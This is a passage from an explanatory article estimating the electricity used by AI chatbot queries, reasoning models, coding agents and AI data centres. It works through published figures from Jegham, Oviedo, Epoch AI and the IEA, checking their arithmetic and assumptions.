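For now, outsiders can only check whether the numbers are plausible. Both company medians fall within the range of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues calculated for the middle half of queries to large models. That is decent evidence against a tenfold error, but this comparison could not reveal a 50% error, which would be enough to reverse the order of Google's and OpenAI's figures.

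According to Elsworth and colleagues, Mistral carried out its life-cycle assessment with the French environmental agency ADEME and the consulting firm Carbone 4, and the result was peer-reviewed. Mistral's figure, 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent for a 400-token reply, was therefore better checked than those of the other two companies, but it can't be used to verify them because it measures emissions and theirs measure energy in watt-hours.

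## How does a per-query figure become a daily and a yearly total?

Jegham and colleagues produced the best-known yearly total for GPT-4o. Their abstract takes a 0.42 Wh query, scales it to 700 million queries a day, and compares the year's electricity with that of 35,000 American homes. Multiplying the two numbers gives much less:

$$700\ \text{million} \times 0.42\ \text{Wh} = 294\ \text{MWh a day} \qquad\qquad 294\ \text{MWh} \times 365 = 107\ \text{GWh a year}$$

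An average American home buys 10,791 kWh of electricity a year, according to the EIA figure that Jegham and colleagues also use, so 107 GWh would supply about 10,000 homes. The other 25,000 homes in the paper's total of 35,000 come from two assumptions in the body of the paper.

### From 10,000 homes to 35,000

Jegham and colleagues first assume that the number of queries grows during the year. They start from 700 million GPT-4o queries a day, increase that by 20% a month from January to May 2025, and then assume slower growth until December. This gives 772 billion queries for the year, about three times the 256 billion that a constant 700 million a day would give.

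The 0.42 Wh figure is for a short query. The second assumption is that a fifth of queries are medium-length and use 1.2 Wh each, which raises the average to 0.58 Wh per query.

| Calculation | Queries in 2025 | Energy per query | Yearly total | American homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million short queries a day | 256 billion | 0.42 Wh | 107 GWh | 10,000 |
| With growth | 772 billion | 0.42 Wh | 324 GWh | 30,000 |
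| With growth and medium-length queries | 772 billion | 0.58 Wh | 448 GWh | 41,500 |
| Published range | 772 billion | 0.51–0.60 Wh | 391–463 GWh | 36,000–43,000 |

Growth adds 217 GWh and the longer queries add 124 GWh. The 35,000 homes mentioned in the abstract use 378 GWh, a little less than the low end of the published range.

The published range is narrow for an estimate with so many assumptions. Jegham and colleagues give standard deviations of about 20% for both query lengths, and raising or lowering both by that much would give 359 to 539 GWh. The range can reasonably be somewhat narrower than that, because test-to-test variation in GPT-4o's speed largely averages out over a year, but errors in the assumptions do not. If 30% of queries were medium-length instead of 20%, the total would rise by 61 GWh, almost the width of the published range.

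There is little direct evidence for the 20%. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, and that programming was a small share. This is consistent with most exchanges being fairly short, but a writing request can easily produce a 1,000-token reply.

### Where the 700 million comes from

Jegham and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o received 700 million queries a day. They started from OpenAI's December 2024 statement that ChatGPT users were sending 1 billion messages a day, and assigned 70% of them to GPT-4o because it was the default model. They describe this share as conservative, but Epoch AI thought GPT-4o mini might be more popular, since free users had only limited access to GPT-4o.

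If GPT-4o answered 40% of the billion messages, its plain daily total would be 168 MWh instead of 294 MWh. The effect on ChatGPT's total depends on how much energy the smaller model, GPT-4o mini, uses. Jegham and colleagues estimate 0.58 Wh for a short GPT-4o mini query, so on their figures sending it more messages would raise the total. If GPT-4o mini instead used a tenth as much energy as GPT-4o, roughly in line with its price, the total would fall by more than a third.

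The growth rate also rests on weak evidence. Jegham and colleagues base it on a reported rise in weekly users from 300 million in December 2024 to 800 million in April 2025, or about 28% a month. The 800 million figure is almost certainly wrong. In August 2025 the Pakistani news channel Samaa TV reported an OpenAI announcement that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in March and was about to reach 700 million.

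But 20% a month is a good guess for messages, which grew faster than users. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) reproduces the totals from the study by Chatterji and colleagues, which counted 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million in June 2025. Growth from 1 billion a day in December 2024 to the June 2025 total works out at about 17% a month.

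### How many messages ChatGPT receives

In July 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. The United Nations University calculates that this is about 29,000 a second in *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 0.42 Wh each, these prompts would draw 44 megawatts continuously.

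The most recent published message count is from August 2025, when OpenAI said that daily messages had passed 3 billion. The next table shows how much energy ChatGPT would have used on each date if GPT-4o had answered every message.

| Date | Messages a day | All short (0.42 Wh) | A fifth medium-length (0.58 Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 451 million | 189 MWh | 262 MWh |
| December 2024 | 1 billion | 420 MWh | 580 MWh |
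| June 2025 | 2.63 billion | 1,103 MWh | 1,524 MWh |
| August 2025 | 3 billion | 1,260 MWh | 1,740 MWh |

The counts may not all cover the same service. Chatterji and colleagues studied the consumer product, while the user total in the August announcement included business and university accounts. Part of the increase between June and August could come from that difference.

OpenAI has since published user numbers, from which we can only guess the number of messages. CTV News reported in July 2026 that the company had more than 1 billion active users across ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and a newer product for office work. In August 2025, weekly users sent an average of about 4.3 messages a day each. At that rate, 1 billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day.

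The rate has probably changed. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people on individual plans were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. That increase can't apply to everyone, because new users keep arriving and the sample left out people who sent no messages in their first 28 days. If it did, the daily count would be about 6.4 billion. A figure between 4 and 6 billion a day seems plausible for mid-2026.

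### How the 2025 projection compares with the traffic

To reach the total of 772 billion queries, GPT-4o would have had to answer an average of 2.7 to 2.9 billion a day from June to December 2025. If it was still answering 70% of ChatGPT's messages, ChatGPT as a whole would have needed about 4 billion messages a day, compared with the 3 billion a day it had in August.

The larger problem is that GPT-4o was replaced in August, and well over half of the projected queries come after that. The later version of the paper includes a case study of GPT-5 but keeps the GPT-4o projection for the full year.

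GPT-4o's total can also be estimated for only the months of 2025 when it actually served, from January to early August. If traffic rose smoothly from 1 billion to 3 billion messages a day over that period, users sent about 400 billion messages. GPT-4o's assumed 70% share is 280 billion, little more than a third of the projection. At 0.58 Wh each, these queries used about 162 GWh, enough to power 15,000 homes for a year. This leaves out software developers' queries and the few users who chose GPT-4o after August.

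The published range is much closer to the energy use of all of ChatGPT. At 3 billion short queries a day and 0.42 Wh per query, ChatGPT would use 460 GWh a year.

### Why a total needs the average

Like the lifetime formula, a yearly total must use the mean energy per query, which a small share of heavy queries can raise far above the median.

Suppose 90% of queries use 0.3 Wh and 10% use 4 Wh. The median is 0.3 Wh, and the average is

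$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.67\ \text{Wh}$$

Multiplying the median energy per query by a billion queries a day gives a daily total of 300 MWh, but the servers use 670 MWh. The 10% of queries that use the most energy account for 60% of the electricity.

The mix that Jegham and colleagues assume also has an average above its median, though the gap is smaller. The median query is a short one that uses 0.42 Wh, and the average is 0.58 Wh. Multiplying 700 million queries by 0.42 Wh therefore leaves out more than a quarter of the energy, even before accounting for any growth.

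For a more realistic mix, we can use the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, whose median was 0.31 Wh and whose middle half of results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The lower edge is about half the median and the upper edge about double. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, has exactly this pattern. Its average depends only on the median and the spread $\sigma$:

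$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(0.60/0.31)}{0.674} \approx 0.98 \qquad\qquad \text{average} = 0.31 \times e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 0.50\ \text{Wh}$$

The 0.674 is the distance, in standard deviations, from the centre of a bell curve to the edge of its middle half. If the whole simulation follows this shape, a billion queries a day use about 500 MWh, 60% more than the 310 MWh calculated from the median. A few very long tasks could raise the real average further.

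The same caution applies to the companies' figures. Chun and colleagues report a median of 0.33 Wh for July 2026. Multiplying that by 4.3 billion messages gives 1.4 GWh a day, which is best read as a minimum. Google's 0.24 Wh can't be turned into a total for Gemini because the company has published neither an average nor the number of prompts.

Mytton points out that some published figures are a third kind of number, the representative case. Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh, for example, is the energy for a single 500-token reply. A representative case gives the right total only if it uses as much energy as the average query. Where energy rises in proportion to the length of the reply, the case should be a reply of average length. Epoch AI's reply is longer than average, so its estimate of 12.5 megawatts for all of ChatGPT may be too high for ordinary chat, though it also leaves out long documents and reasoning.

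### Everyday comparisons

Few people can tell whether 400 GWh is large or small without a familiar comparison, so researchers convert totals into the energy used by homes, hospitals or web searches. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) lists this difficulty among the reasons why AI's impact is hard to judge. The choice of comparison then strongly affects how large the total seems.

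Homes are a reasonable unit, but the electricity use assumed per home varies by source. Rottenberg and colleagues repeat an International Energy Agency comparison in which a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, or 8,760 kWh a year each. At that rate, the same 391 GWh would supply about 45,000 homes, compared with 36,000 using the EIA's household figure.

A comparison with homes also compares a worldwide service with one country's households. The 35,000 homes are less than 0.03% of the roughly 130 million households in the United States, while ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025. At 2.5 billion messages a day and 0.42 Wh each, the average weekly user accounted for 1.5 Wh a day, compared with about 29,000 Wh a day for an American home.

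Jegham and colleagues also compare their total with the energy use of 50 hospitals and 325 universities. These comparisons add no evidence, since they divide the same total by different numbers. The hospitals use 7.6 GWh each, so the plain product of 107 GWh would match 14 of them. The universities use 1.2 GWh each, as much as 111 homes. That seems far too little for a whole campus and looks more like what a single large building uses.

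Jegham and colleagues' figures for one person have similar problems. They assume eight queries a day, about twice the daily average for weekly users, although eight could be right for people who use ChatGPT on a given day. Eight short queries at 0.42 Wh come to 3.4 Wh, not the 3.73 Wh in the paper. Eight medium-length queries come to 9.7 Wh, which they equate with fully charging two smartphones. That is less than one full charge for a phone battery rated at 4,000 milliamp-hours and 3.85 volts, which stores about 15 Wh.

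The most popular comparison, with a web search, is also the least reliable. Jegham and colleagues put a short GPT-4o query about 40% above a Google search, using the same 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search that de Vries used. Servers have since become far more efficient, which would lower that figure, but Google has also added AI-written answers to its results, which would raise it for some searches. If an ordinary search now used 0.03 Wh, a GPT-4o query would use 14 times as much. If the search included an AI answer at 0.24 Wh, the two would be much closer.

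Keeping the old search figure has also made chatbots' energy use appear to fall relative to search, when only the chatbot estimate changed. The ratio of energy per chatbot query to energy per search is about ten with de Vries's estimate, one with Epoch AI's, and 0.8 with Google's median for Gemini.

The comparison with search looks different for yearly totals. Jegham and colleagues say their 772 billion queries equal about 15% of Google's searches in 2024, which implies roughly 5 trillion searches. At 0.3 Wh each, those searches would have used about 1,500 GWh, more than three times the projected total for GPT-4o.

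Video streaming is a slightly better comparison because its energy estimate is more recent. Willison (2025) divided Altman's 0.34 Wh by an International Energy Agency estimate that an hour of Netflix used 0.12 to 0.24 kWh in 2019, and found that one query uses as much energy as 5 to 10 seconds of video. By the same figures, 2.5 billion queries a day use as much electricity as 3.5 to 7 million hours of streaming.

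## How much do reasoning, long inputs and agents add?

The 2025 projection for GPT-4o assumes that 80% of queries are short and the rest are medium-length. Some uses take far more energy. A reasoning model may write pages of working before it answers, a user may upload a whole book, and a coding agent may call the model dozens of times to carry out one instruction. Even a small share of such uses can take more energy in total than all the ordinary chat.

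### Longer replies

A reply twice as long takes twice as many decode steps, and the steps become more expensive as the reply grows, because the chip has to load the stored entries for all the earlier tokens from the KV cache each time. In simplified form, the energy of a query according to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* is

$$E = a\,n_{\text{in}} + c\,n_{\text{out}} + b\left(n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}} + \frac{n_{\text{out}}^2}{2}\right)$$

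Here $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, $a$ is the energy to read one input token, $c$ is the basic energy to write one output token, and $b$ is the energy to load one stored token's entries once. The researchers fitted the formula to tests of 13 small open models on H100s, and its predictions were off by about 12% on average.

Long replies also take up memory that other queries could use. A hypothetical model with 100 layers that stores 2,000 one-byte numbers per layer for each token needs 200 kilobytes per token. A server with 200 gigabytes free for this data could hold about 1,250 queries of 800 tokens each, 180 queries of 5,500 tokens, or 14 of 68,000. It would run out of processing speed long before it held 1,250 queries, so memory rarely limits ordinary chat. With very long queries, memory runs out first, and each query then accounts for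 a larger share of the server's power.

In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) measured how much energy a chip saves by writing several answers at once. They had two small models answer each maths problem eight times, which improves accuracy because a program can pick the most common answer. Writing the eight answers one after another used 4.6 to 4.9 times as much chip energy as writing them in a single batch, although the total amount of text was almost the same.

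Oviedo and colleagues simulated long queries on commercial-scale servers, with a median reply of 5,000 tokens, which they describe as 15 times longer than typical queries. The median energy per query rose 13-fold, from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh, and the middle half of the results lay between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. In the version published in *Joule*, they attribute the increase to the extra tokens and to servers handling fewer queries at once.

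Their numbers include little of the second effect. Dividing the medians by the reply lengths gives 3.7 joules per token for ordinary queries and only 2.8 for long ones. They had no test data for replies longer than 4,000 tokens and held the server's speed constant beyond that point, which they acknowledge probably underestimates the energy used by very long replies. Measurements they cite from the ML.ENERGY benchmark suggest the same. On Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a median of 7.45 Wh for replies averaging 11,287 tokens. DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, used 3.32 Wh for replies averaging 8,968 tokens. R1's replies were 26% longer and used 2.2 times the energy, though the two tests may also have differed in batch size.

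### Reasoning models

Jegham and colleagues applied their timing method to GPT-5, which can do more or less reasoning before it answers. The table gives their estimates in watt-hours for GPT-5 and some earlier OpenAI models, using the same query lengths as their GPT-4o estimates, with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens of input.

| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
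| o3-mini | 0.67 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 3.0 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.67 | 2.33 | – |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | – | 17.15 | 33.8 |

High reasoning raises the energy of a medium GPT-5 query from 2.33 Wh to 17.15 Wh, more than seven times as much. If GPT-5 gets the same share of a server that Jegham and colleagues assign to GPT-4o, 0.73 kilowatts, these figures correspond to about 11 and 85 seconds of processing. Both energy figures assume a batch of eight queries. If thirty queries share the server, both fall to about a quarter, but the ratio between them stays the same.

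At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini used less energy on long queries than on medium ones. The amount of hidden reasoning probably affects energy use more than the length of the prompt does, and a long document can come with an easy question that needs little reasoning.

Everyday questions need less reasoning. On five chat questions, Epoch AI found that GPT-4o wrote 540 tokens on average, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 1,390, 1,370 and 1,790. At the 2.1 joules per token that Epoch AI's estimate implies for GPT-4o, a 1,390-token reply uses about 0.8 Wh. Five questions are too few to establish an average, but they suggest that reasoning adds a factor of two or three for ordinary chat, rather than seven or thirteen.

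### If a tenth of queries are long

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that 1 billion ordinary queries a day need 0.7 GWh, and that the total rises to 1.7 GWh if 10% of them are long. Working backwards gives the energy per query:

$$\frac{0.7\ \text{GWh}}{1\ \text{billion}} = 0.7\ \text{Wh} \qquad\qquad \frac{1.7 - 0.9 \times 0.7\ \text{GWh}}{100\ \text{million}} = 10.7\ \text{Wh}$$

The long tenth of the queries therefore uses about 63% of the electricity. Both results are well above the published medians, because the totals include the 31% overhead and reflect the mean. The medians alone would give much lower totals:

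| Calculation | All ordinary | 10% long |
|---|---|---|
| Medians only (0.31 and 3.91 Wh) | 0.31 GWh | 0.67 GWh |
| Medians plus 31% | 0.41 GWh | 0.88 GWh |
| Oviedo and colleagues' simulation | 0.7 GWh | 1.7 GWh |

Each percentage point of long queries adds about 0.1 GWh a day, so a 7% share would double the ordinary total. The 10% share is an assumption. Oviedo and colleagues also estimate that better models, software and chips could cut the 1.7 GWh to 0.8, which would almost cancel the effect of the long queries.

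### Long inputs and caching

Epoch AI estimates that a GPT-4o query uses around 2.5 Wh with 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a magazine feature, and almost 40 Wh with 100,000 tokens, or 200 pages. Both estimates assume a 500-token reply. Ten times as much input takes 16 times the energy because the model relates every input token to the others, so part of the work grows with the square of the input's length. If that growth continued, a million tokens would need around 100 times as much energy as 100,000, or about 4 kWh, enough to run an American home for more than three hours. Google has offered models that accept one to two million tokens, so its engineers have almost certainly found a more efficient method. Epoch AI does not know whether OpenAI uses one.

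The 40 Wh figure may well be too high. All of Epoch AI's assumptions erred towards high energy use, and Ruf and Detyniecki measured only 0.28 Wh when a small model read 112,000 tokens. If a model 20 times larger used 20 times as much energy, and the rest of the data centre doubled the total, reading the same input would use about 11 Wh.

A chatbot resends the whole conversation with each new message. If the server has kept the KV cache from the previous message, it can skip prefill for everything it has already processed. This is called prompt caching or prefix caching. Asking ten questions about an uploaded 100,000-token document would use about 400 Wh without caching, on Epoch AI's figures. With caching, processing the document uses 40 Wh once and each later question adds about 0.3 Wh, for a total of about 43 Wh.

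That total leaves out the energy the chip uses to load the stored entries for every token it writes. Epoch AI considers this minor. *The SIMPLE Law* suggests otherwise for agents, whose requests are mostly stored input. It estimates that an agent's request uses 13.0 times the energy of a chat request without caching, and 4.8 times with it. Caching removes 93% of the energy for reading the input, and loading the cache makes up 86% of what is left. But the researchers fitted the formula to models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, so applying it to a 68,000-token request is a long extrapolation.

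The server also has to store the cache between messages. According to *CacheWise* (2026), which analyses how programmers use the coding agent Claude Code, the cache grows with each call and stays in memory for the whole session. Without the cache, the server would have to do orders of magnitude more arithmetic.

### Agents

A coding agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's instruction, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result and chooses again. Each step is a separate call to the model, and the input grows as results accumulate.

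In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied 13.5 million Microsoft GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. The median session had 15 calls to the model, and the average was about 41. The agent itself started 87% of the calls. The median call had 68,000 tokens of input and 247 of output, not counting reasoning.

How much of that input comes from the cache varies a lot. It averages 90% while the agent is working, but falls to 55% when the user sends a new message, often after several minutes away, and to 8% when the user switches to another model. To see what this means for energy, we can use rates that the blogger Simon Couch derived from Epoch AI's work and Anthropic's prices. As *WFDB-x* (2026) reports them, they are 390 Wh per million fresh input tokens, 39 per million cached tokens and 1,950 per million output tokens. For Copilot's median call they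 give:

| Situation | Input from cache | Energy for the call |
|---|---|---|
| During a task | 90% | 5.5 Wh |
| New message from the user | 55% | 13.9 Wh |
| After switching models | 8% | 25.1 Wh |

These rates are rough. They put a 500-token reply at almost 1 Wh, more than three times Epoch AI's own estimate. For an average Copilot instruction, with 582,500 input tokens (545,300 of them cached) and 4,000 output tokens, they give about 44 Wh. At these rates, the sample's 3.2 million users would together use 3 to 4 GWh in the week. That is about 0.5 GWh a day, as much as 1.5 billion ChatGPT messages at OpenAI's median of 0.33 Wh.

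Several people have estimated the energy of their own sessions with Claude Code, which records the tokens in each call. In the newsletter The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated that eight weeks of his own use took about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh depending on the method. He typed 1,138 instructions in that time, which led to more than 14,000 calls and 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them cached. His median session used 600 Wh. He reports that Couch's median session used 41 Wh, and that the carbon accounting company Watershed estimates 50 to 500 Wh for agent tasks with 5 to 50 calls.

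In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) analysed one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks, covering 42 sessions and nearly a billion tokens. They estimate 250 kWh with a model that includes the energy of loading the cache. EcoLogits, a calculator that ignores input, gives about 10 kWh. The two methods differ most in how they treat cached tokens. A typical call, with 153,000 cached tokens, uses an estimated 0.71 Wh according to EcoLogits, 11.5 Wh if the chip has to load the cache for each new token, and 30.1 Wh if it has to process all the input again. Couch's rates would give about 7 Wh.

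Vartziotis and colleagues could check their model only against requests with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, far shorter than these, so the 250 kWh estimate may not be more accurate than a price-based one. But 10 kWh would be right only if loading a book-length cache hundreds of times used no energy, which is very unlikely.

| Claude Code use | Tokens per session | Energy per session | Energy per million tokens |
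|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 Wh |
| Hausfather, median session | about 10 million | 600 Wh | 60 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, average session | 24 million | 6 kWh | 252 Wh |
| *WFDB-x*, main session of a software project | 1,388 million | 70 kWh | 50 Wh |

Anthropic does not publish the energy use of its models, so all four figures are estimates. Three of them lie between 50 and 69 Wh per million tokens, but they all assume that cached tokens use a tenth as much energy as fresh ones, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

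### Queries, tokens and tasks

A chatbot usually gives one reply to each message, but an agent can call the model many times to carry out one instruction, so its energy use per query depends on what counts as a query. For Hausfather's use of Claude Code, the same estimate gives about 12 Wh per call to the model, 150 Wh per instruction, 600 Wh for the median session and 3 kWh for an average day. Oviedo and colleagues define a query as one input and the reply to it, which for an agent is a single call. By that definition, Hausfather's queries use 50 times as much energy as Google's median Gemini prompt, or about 600 times as much if a query is an instruction.

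Identical instructions can use very different amounts of energy depending on how long the session has run, because the model re-reads everything that came before. In the sessions that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, the average number of cached tokens per call rose from 70,000 near the start to 372,000 near the end. They estimate that starting every task in a new session would have cut the energy by about 60%.

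Counting tokens avoids some of these problems. If each kind of token has a known rate $r$, the energy of any piece of work is the sum over its calls:

$$E = \sum_{\text{calls}} \left( r_{\text{fresh}}\,n_{\text{fresh}} + r_{\text{cached}}\,n_{\text{cached}} + r_{\text{out}}\,n_{\text{out}} \right)$$

Token counts are usually available but easy to get wrong. Claude Code's logs repeat the same usage figures on several lines, and Hausfather found that adding up every line more than doubles the total. An agent can also assign part of its work to helpers called subagents. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main log leaves out about nine tenths of the subagents' tokens because it records only each subagent's last call.

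The rates are much less certain. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, calculated that a server running the open model Kimi K3 uses about 0.14 kWh per million tokens of all kinds. For other models, he assumed that energy use is proportional to price, at 0.2 kWh per dollar, and estimated that his coding agents had used 1,200 kWh in about six months. Applying the Kimi K3 rate to the roughly 6 billion tokens in his records gives 840 kWh. Couch's rates give only about 340 kWh, because they assign so little energy to cached tokens, which make up 98% of the total.

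Prices can also change without any change in energy. For Claude Opus 5.5, the model behind the *WFDB-x* estimate, Anthropic charges a twentieth as much for cached tokens as for fresh input. Couch had assumed a tenth, and using a twentieth would lower the estimate from 70 kWh to about 44 kWh, although the servers did the same work.

The energy used per cached token may not be fixed. In the formula from *The SIMPLE Law*, the energy for loading the cache depends on the input length multiplied by the output length. A call that writes 1,000 tokens loads the stored input 1,000 times, compared with ten times for a call that writes ten. A rate calculated from short replies would therefore be too low for long ones.

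An energy figure per task is closer to what users want to know, as long as it includes failed attempts. Suppose one agent uses 50 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another uses 80 Wh and succeeds 90% of the time. If users retry until the job is done, the first averages 100 Wh per finished task and the second 89 Wh, so the second uses less energy overall despite using more per attempt. In Copilot, Liu and colleagues found that tools failed in 9% of turns and that the retries multiplied the computation by up to four.

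Tasks vary too much for one average to describe them, so the alternative is to use a standard set of sessions. Sustainable AI Group's CLEER offers light, typical and heavy agent sessions. It cannot show which model finishes a task with less energy, because it assigns the same session to an agent that needs ten calls and one that needs forty.

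## Do the query totals match the electricity that AI data centres use?

At 2.5 billion messages a day and 0.3 Wh each, ChatGPT's ordinary queries use 750 MWh a day, an average draw of 31 megawatts. Scott Logic (2025), a software consultancy, used Altman's 0.34 Wh and calculated 850 MWh a day, or 35 megawatts. On Epoch AI's assumptions, about 30,000 H100s could handle the 2.5 billion messages. Traffic has grown since then, and at the 4 to 6 billion messages a day that seem plausible for mid-2026, OpenAI's median of 0.33 Wh gives 55 to 83 megawatts.

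AI worldwide uses hundreds of times as much electricity as ChatGPT's ordinary queries did in mid-2025. Ostrovsky puts AI computing at tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand of around 30 gigawatts. The first phase of a single Meta data centre, due in early 2028, will have a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, more than 50 times what those ChatGPT queries drew.

### Counting machines instead of queries

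Analysts can estimate AI's electricity use without query data by counting the servers that manufacturers ship and working out how much power they draw. The International Energy Agency (IEA) does this, according to its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026).

The agency's summary of that work, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the electricity use of all the world's data centres in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh; 1 TWh is 1,000 GWh), an average draw of 55 gigawatts. The IEA projected 950 TWh for 2030. By November the projection was roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

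Most of those data centres do ordinary computing, and the IEA has separated out AI in two ways. Its 2025 model, which *Energy demand from AI* summarises, splits servers into conventional ones and "accelerated" ones, which contain GPUs or similar chips. The agency expected the electricity use of accelerated servers to grow by 30% a year to 2030, compared with 9% for conventional servers, and this growth to account for almost half of the 530 TWh total increase in data-centre electricity use. These figures imply that accelerated servers used about 65 TWh in 2024, excluding the cooling, storage and networking around them.

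The 2026 report counts all the electricity used by data centres with large numbers of accelerated servers. The IEA expects these AI-focused sites to use about 465 TWh in 2030, slightly more than three times their 2025 level, which implies about 150 TWh in 2025. Their use grew by 50% that year, so they used about 100 TWh in 2024. The difference between 65 and 100 TWh is about what the equipment other than servers would use, since servers take around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre.

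Using 150 TWh a year means drawing 17 gigawatts on average. If AI-focused sites grow by 25 to 50% in 2026, they will draw 21 to 26 gigawatts, which is 700 to 800 times ChatGPT's 31 megawatts. Ostrovsky's "tens of gigawatts" fits this range if he means the maximum power of the equipment. If chips draw 60 to 80% of their rated power, 30 gigawatts of equipment would draw 18 to 24 gigawatts. This agreement is weak confirmation, because both estimates probably start from chip sales.

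The boundary between AI and other computing is also rough, because AI-focused sites run some other software and some AI runs on ordinary processors elsewhere. Server counts do not separate training from inference either.

### What fills the gap

The 31-megawatt figure is based on the assumption that every message is an ordinary one. In the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, a billion queries a day use about 1.8 GWh if a tenth of them are long. At that rate, 4 to 6 billion ChatGPT messages a day would draw 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts, which is about 10 to 15 times the 31 megawatts but still only about 2% of the total.

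Including other companies' chatbots closes little of the gap between the query totals and the electricity that AI data centres use. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional web searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, or under 0.5 gigawatts. Google alone handles roughly 5 trillion searches a year, so 4 TWh would allow up to 0.8 Wh for each, more than twice the medians that Google and OpenAI report. Ordinary text chat from all companies combined is therefore very unlikely to use more than about a gigawatt.

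Agents could account for much more. The Copilot sessions from June 2026 used an estimated 0.5 GWh a day, or 0.02 gigawatts, but they came from only one product. Hausfather's use of Claude Code averaged about 3 kWh a day. Ten million people using that much would draw 1.25 gigawatts, and 80 million would draw 10 gigawatts. Nobody has published how many people use agents this heavily. The IEA reports that the major model providers tripled their active users in a year while their revenue grew fivefold. This suggests that the average user is paying for heavier use, though higher prices could also explain part of the difference.

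There is even less evidence about images and video. OpenAI's sample of queries included images and audio but not video. The IEA says that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. If a video clip used a thousand times as much energy as a 0.3 Wh text query, it would use 300 Wh, and 100 million clips a day would draw an average of 1.25 gigawatts.

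Some AI work involves no queries. Ostrovsky mentions systems that forecast the weather, sort photos and subtitle videos. Social networks also use AI to choose what each user sees. This work could use a lot of electricity. Meta devoted about 70% of its AI power capacity to inference in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

Training and experiments are probably the largest part that we can estimate. Ostrovsky expects frontier training to need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if its power keeps doubling every year, which implies about 0.6 gigawatts for a frontier run in 2026. Doubling Grok 4's 320 GWh once and spreading it over a quarter of a year, about the length of a final run, gives about 0.3 gigawatts. The final run makes up less than a quarter of development compute, so a developer's average power for all development over the year is at least equal to the power of its final run. Ten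 such developers would draw 3 to 6 gigawatts. Ten is a high count for frontier developers, but many smaller developers train models too.

Idle machines and related overheads use too little energy to explain a gap of several hundredfold. Idle machines account for about 10% of the energy in Google's measurement, and Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for uneven demand, networking and reserve machines together.

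The difference between capacity and average draw matters more, because announcements about data centres usually give capacity. *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* (Kolasi and Damiani, 2026), a long newsletter article, puts the capacity of the world's data centres at about 125 gigawatts in 2025. The IEA's 485 TWh equals an average draw of 55 gigawatts, or 44% of that capacity. According to the IEA, operators fill new data centres with servers gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first. The load also varies from moment to moment, and in AI data centres it repeatedly swings by more than half of the rated capacity within a second.

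| Part of AI's power use in 2026 | Average power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with a tenth of queries long | 0.3–0.45 GW | Simulated queries, inferred traffic |
| All web searches, if done by AI | Under 0.5 GW | IEA calculation |
| Agents | 1.25 GW | Illustration: 10 million heavy users |
| Video | 1.25 GW | Illustration: 100 million clips a day |
| Training and experiments | 3–6 GW | Illustration: ten frontier developers |
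| Not assigned | 12–15 GW | What remains of 21 GW |

More than half of the total remains unassigned even with generous guesses. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and business software that calls models through an API must use much of it, but no company publishes the figures needed to divide it among them.

The same mismatch appears within ChatGPT. According to the 2024 report that Willison quoted, ChatGPT had the equivalent of 290,000 A100 chips in July of that year. In eight-chip servers, these would draw up to 236 megawatts. If OpenAI had used H100s, which are about three times as fast, about 90,000 would have been enough, drawing up to 117 megawatts. But the 451 million messages that users sent each day in June 2024 would have needed less than 6 megawatts at 0.3 Wh each. OpenAI may have kept many of the chips for busy periods, or for images, voice and long replies. If the chips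 drew half their maximum power on average, ChatGPT would have used at least 3 Wh per message, including the energy for everything else the chips did. The chip count is second-hand and may be wrong, but the mean energy per message in 2024 could have been well above that of an ordinary message.

A chat message can therefore use 0.3 Wh while the industry draws more than 20 gigawatts, and neither figure shows that inference uses most of the power. Inference would take about 16% of the 21 gigawatts if all of the unassigned power went to training and experiments, and could take as much as 86% if all of it went to inference. The fast growth of the total doesn't show which uses more either, because companies are expanding both training and inference.

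### A much higher estimate

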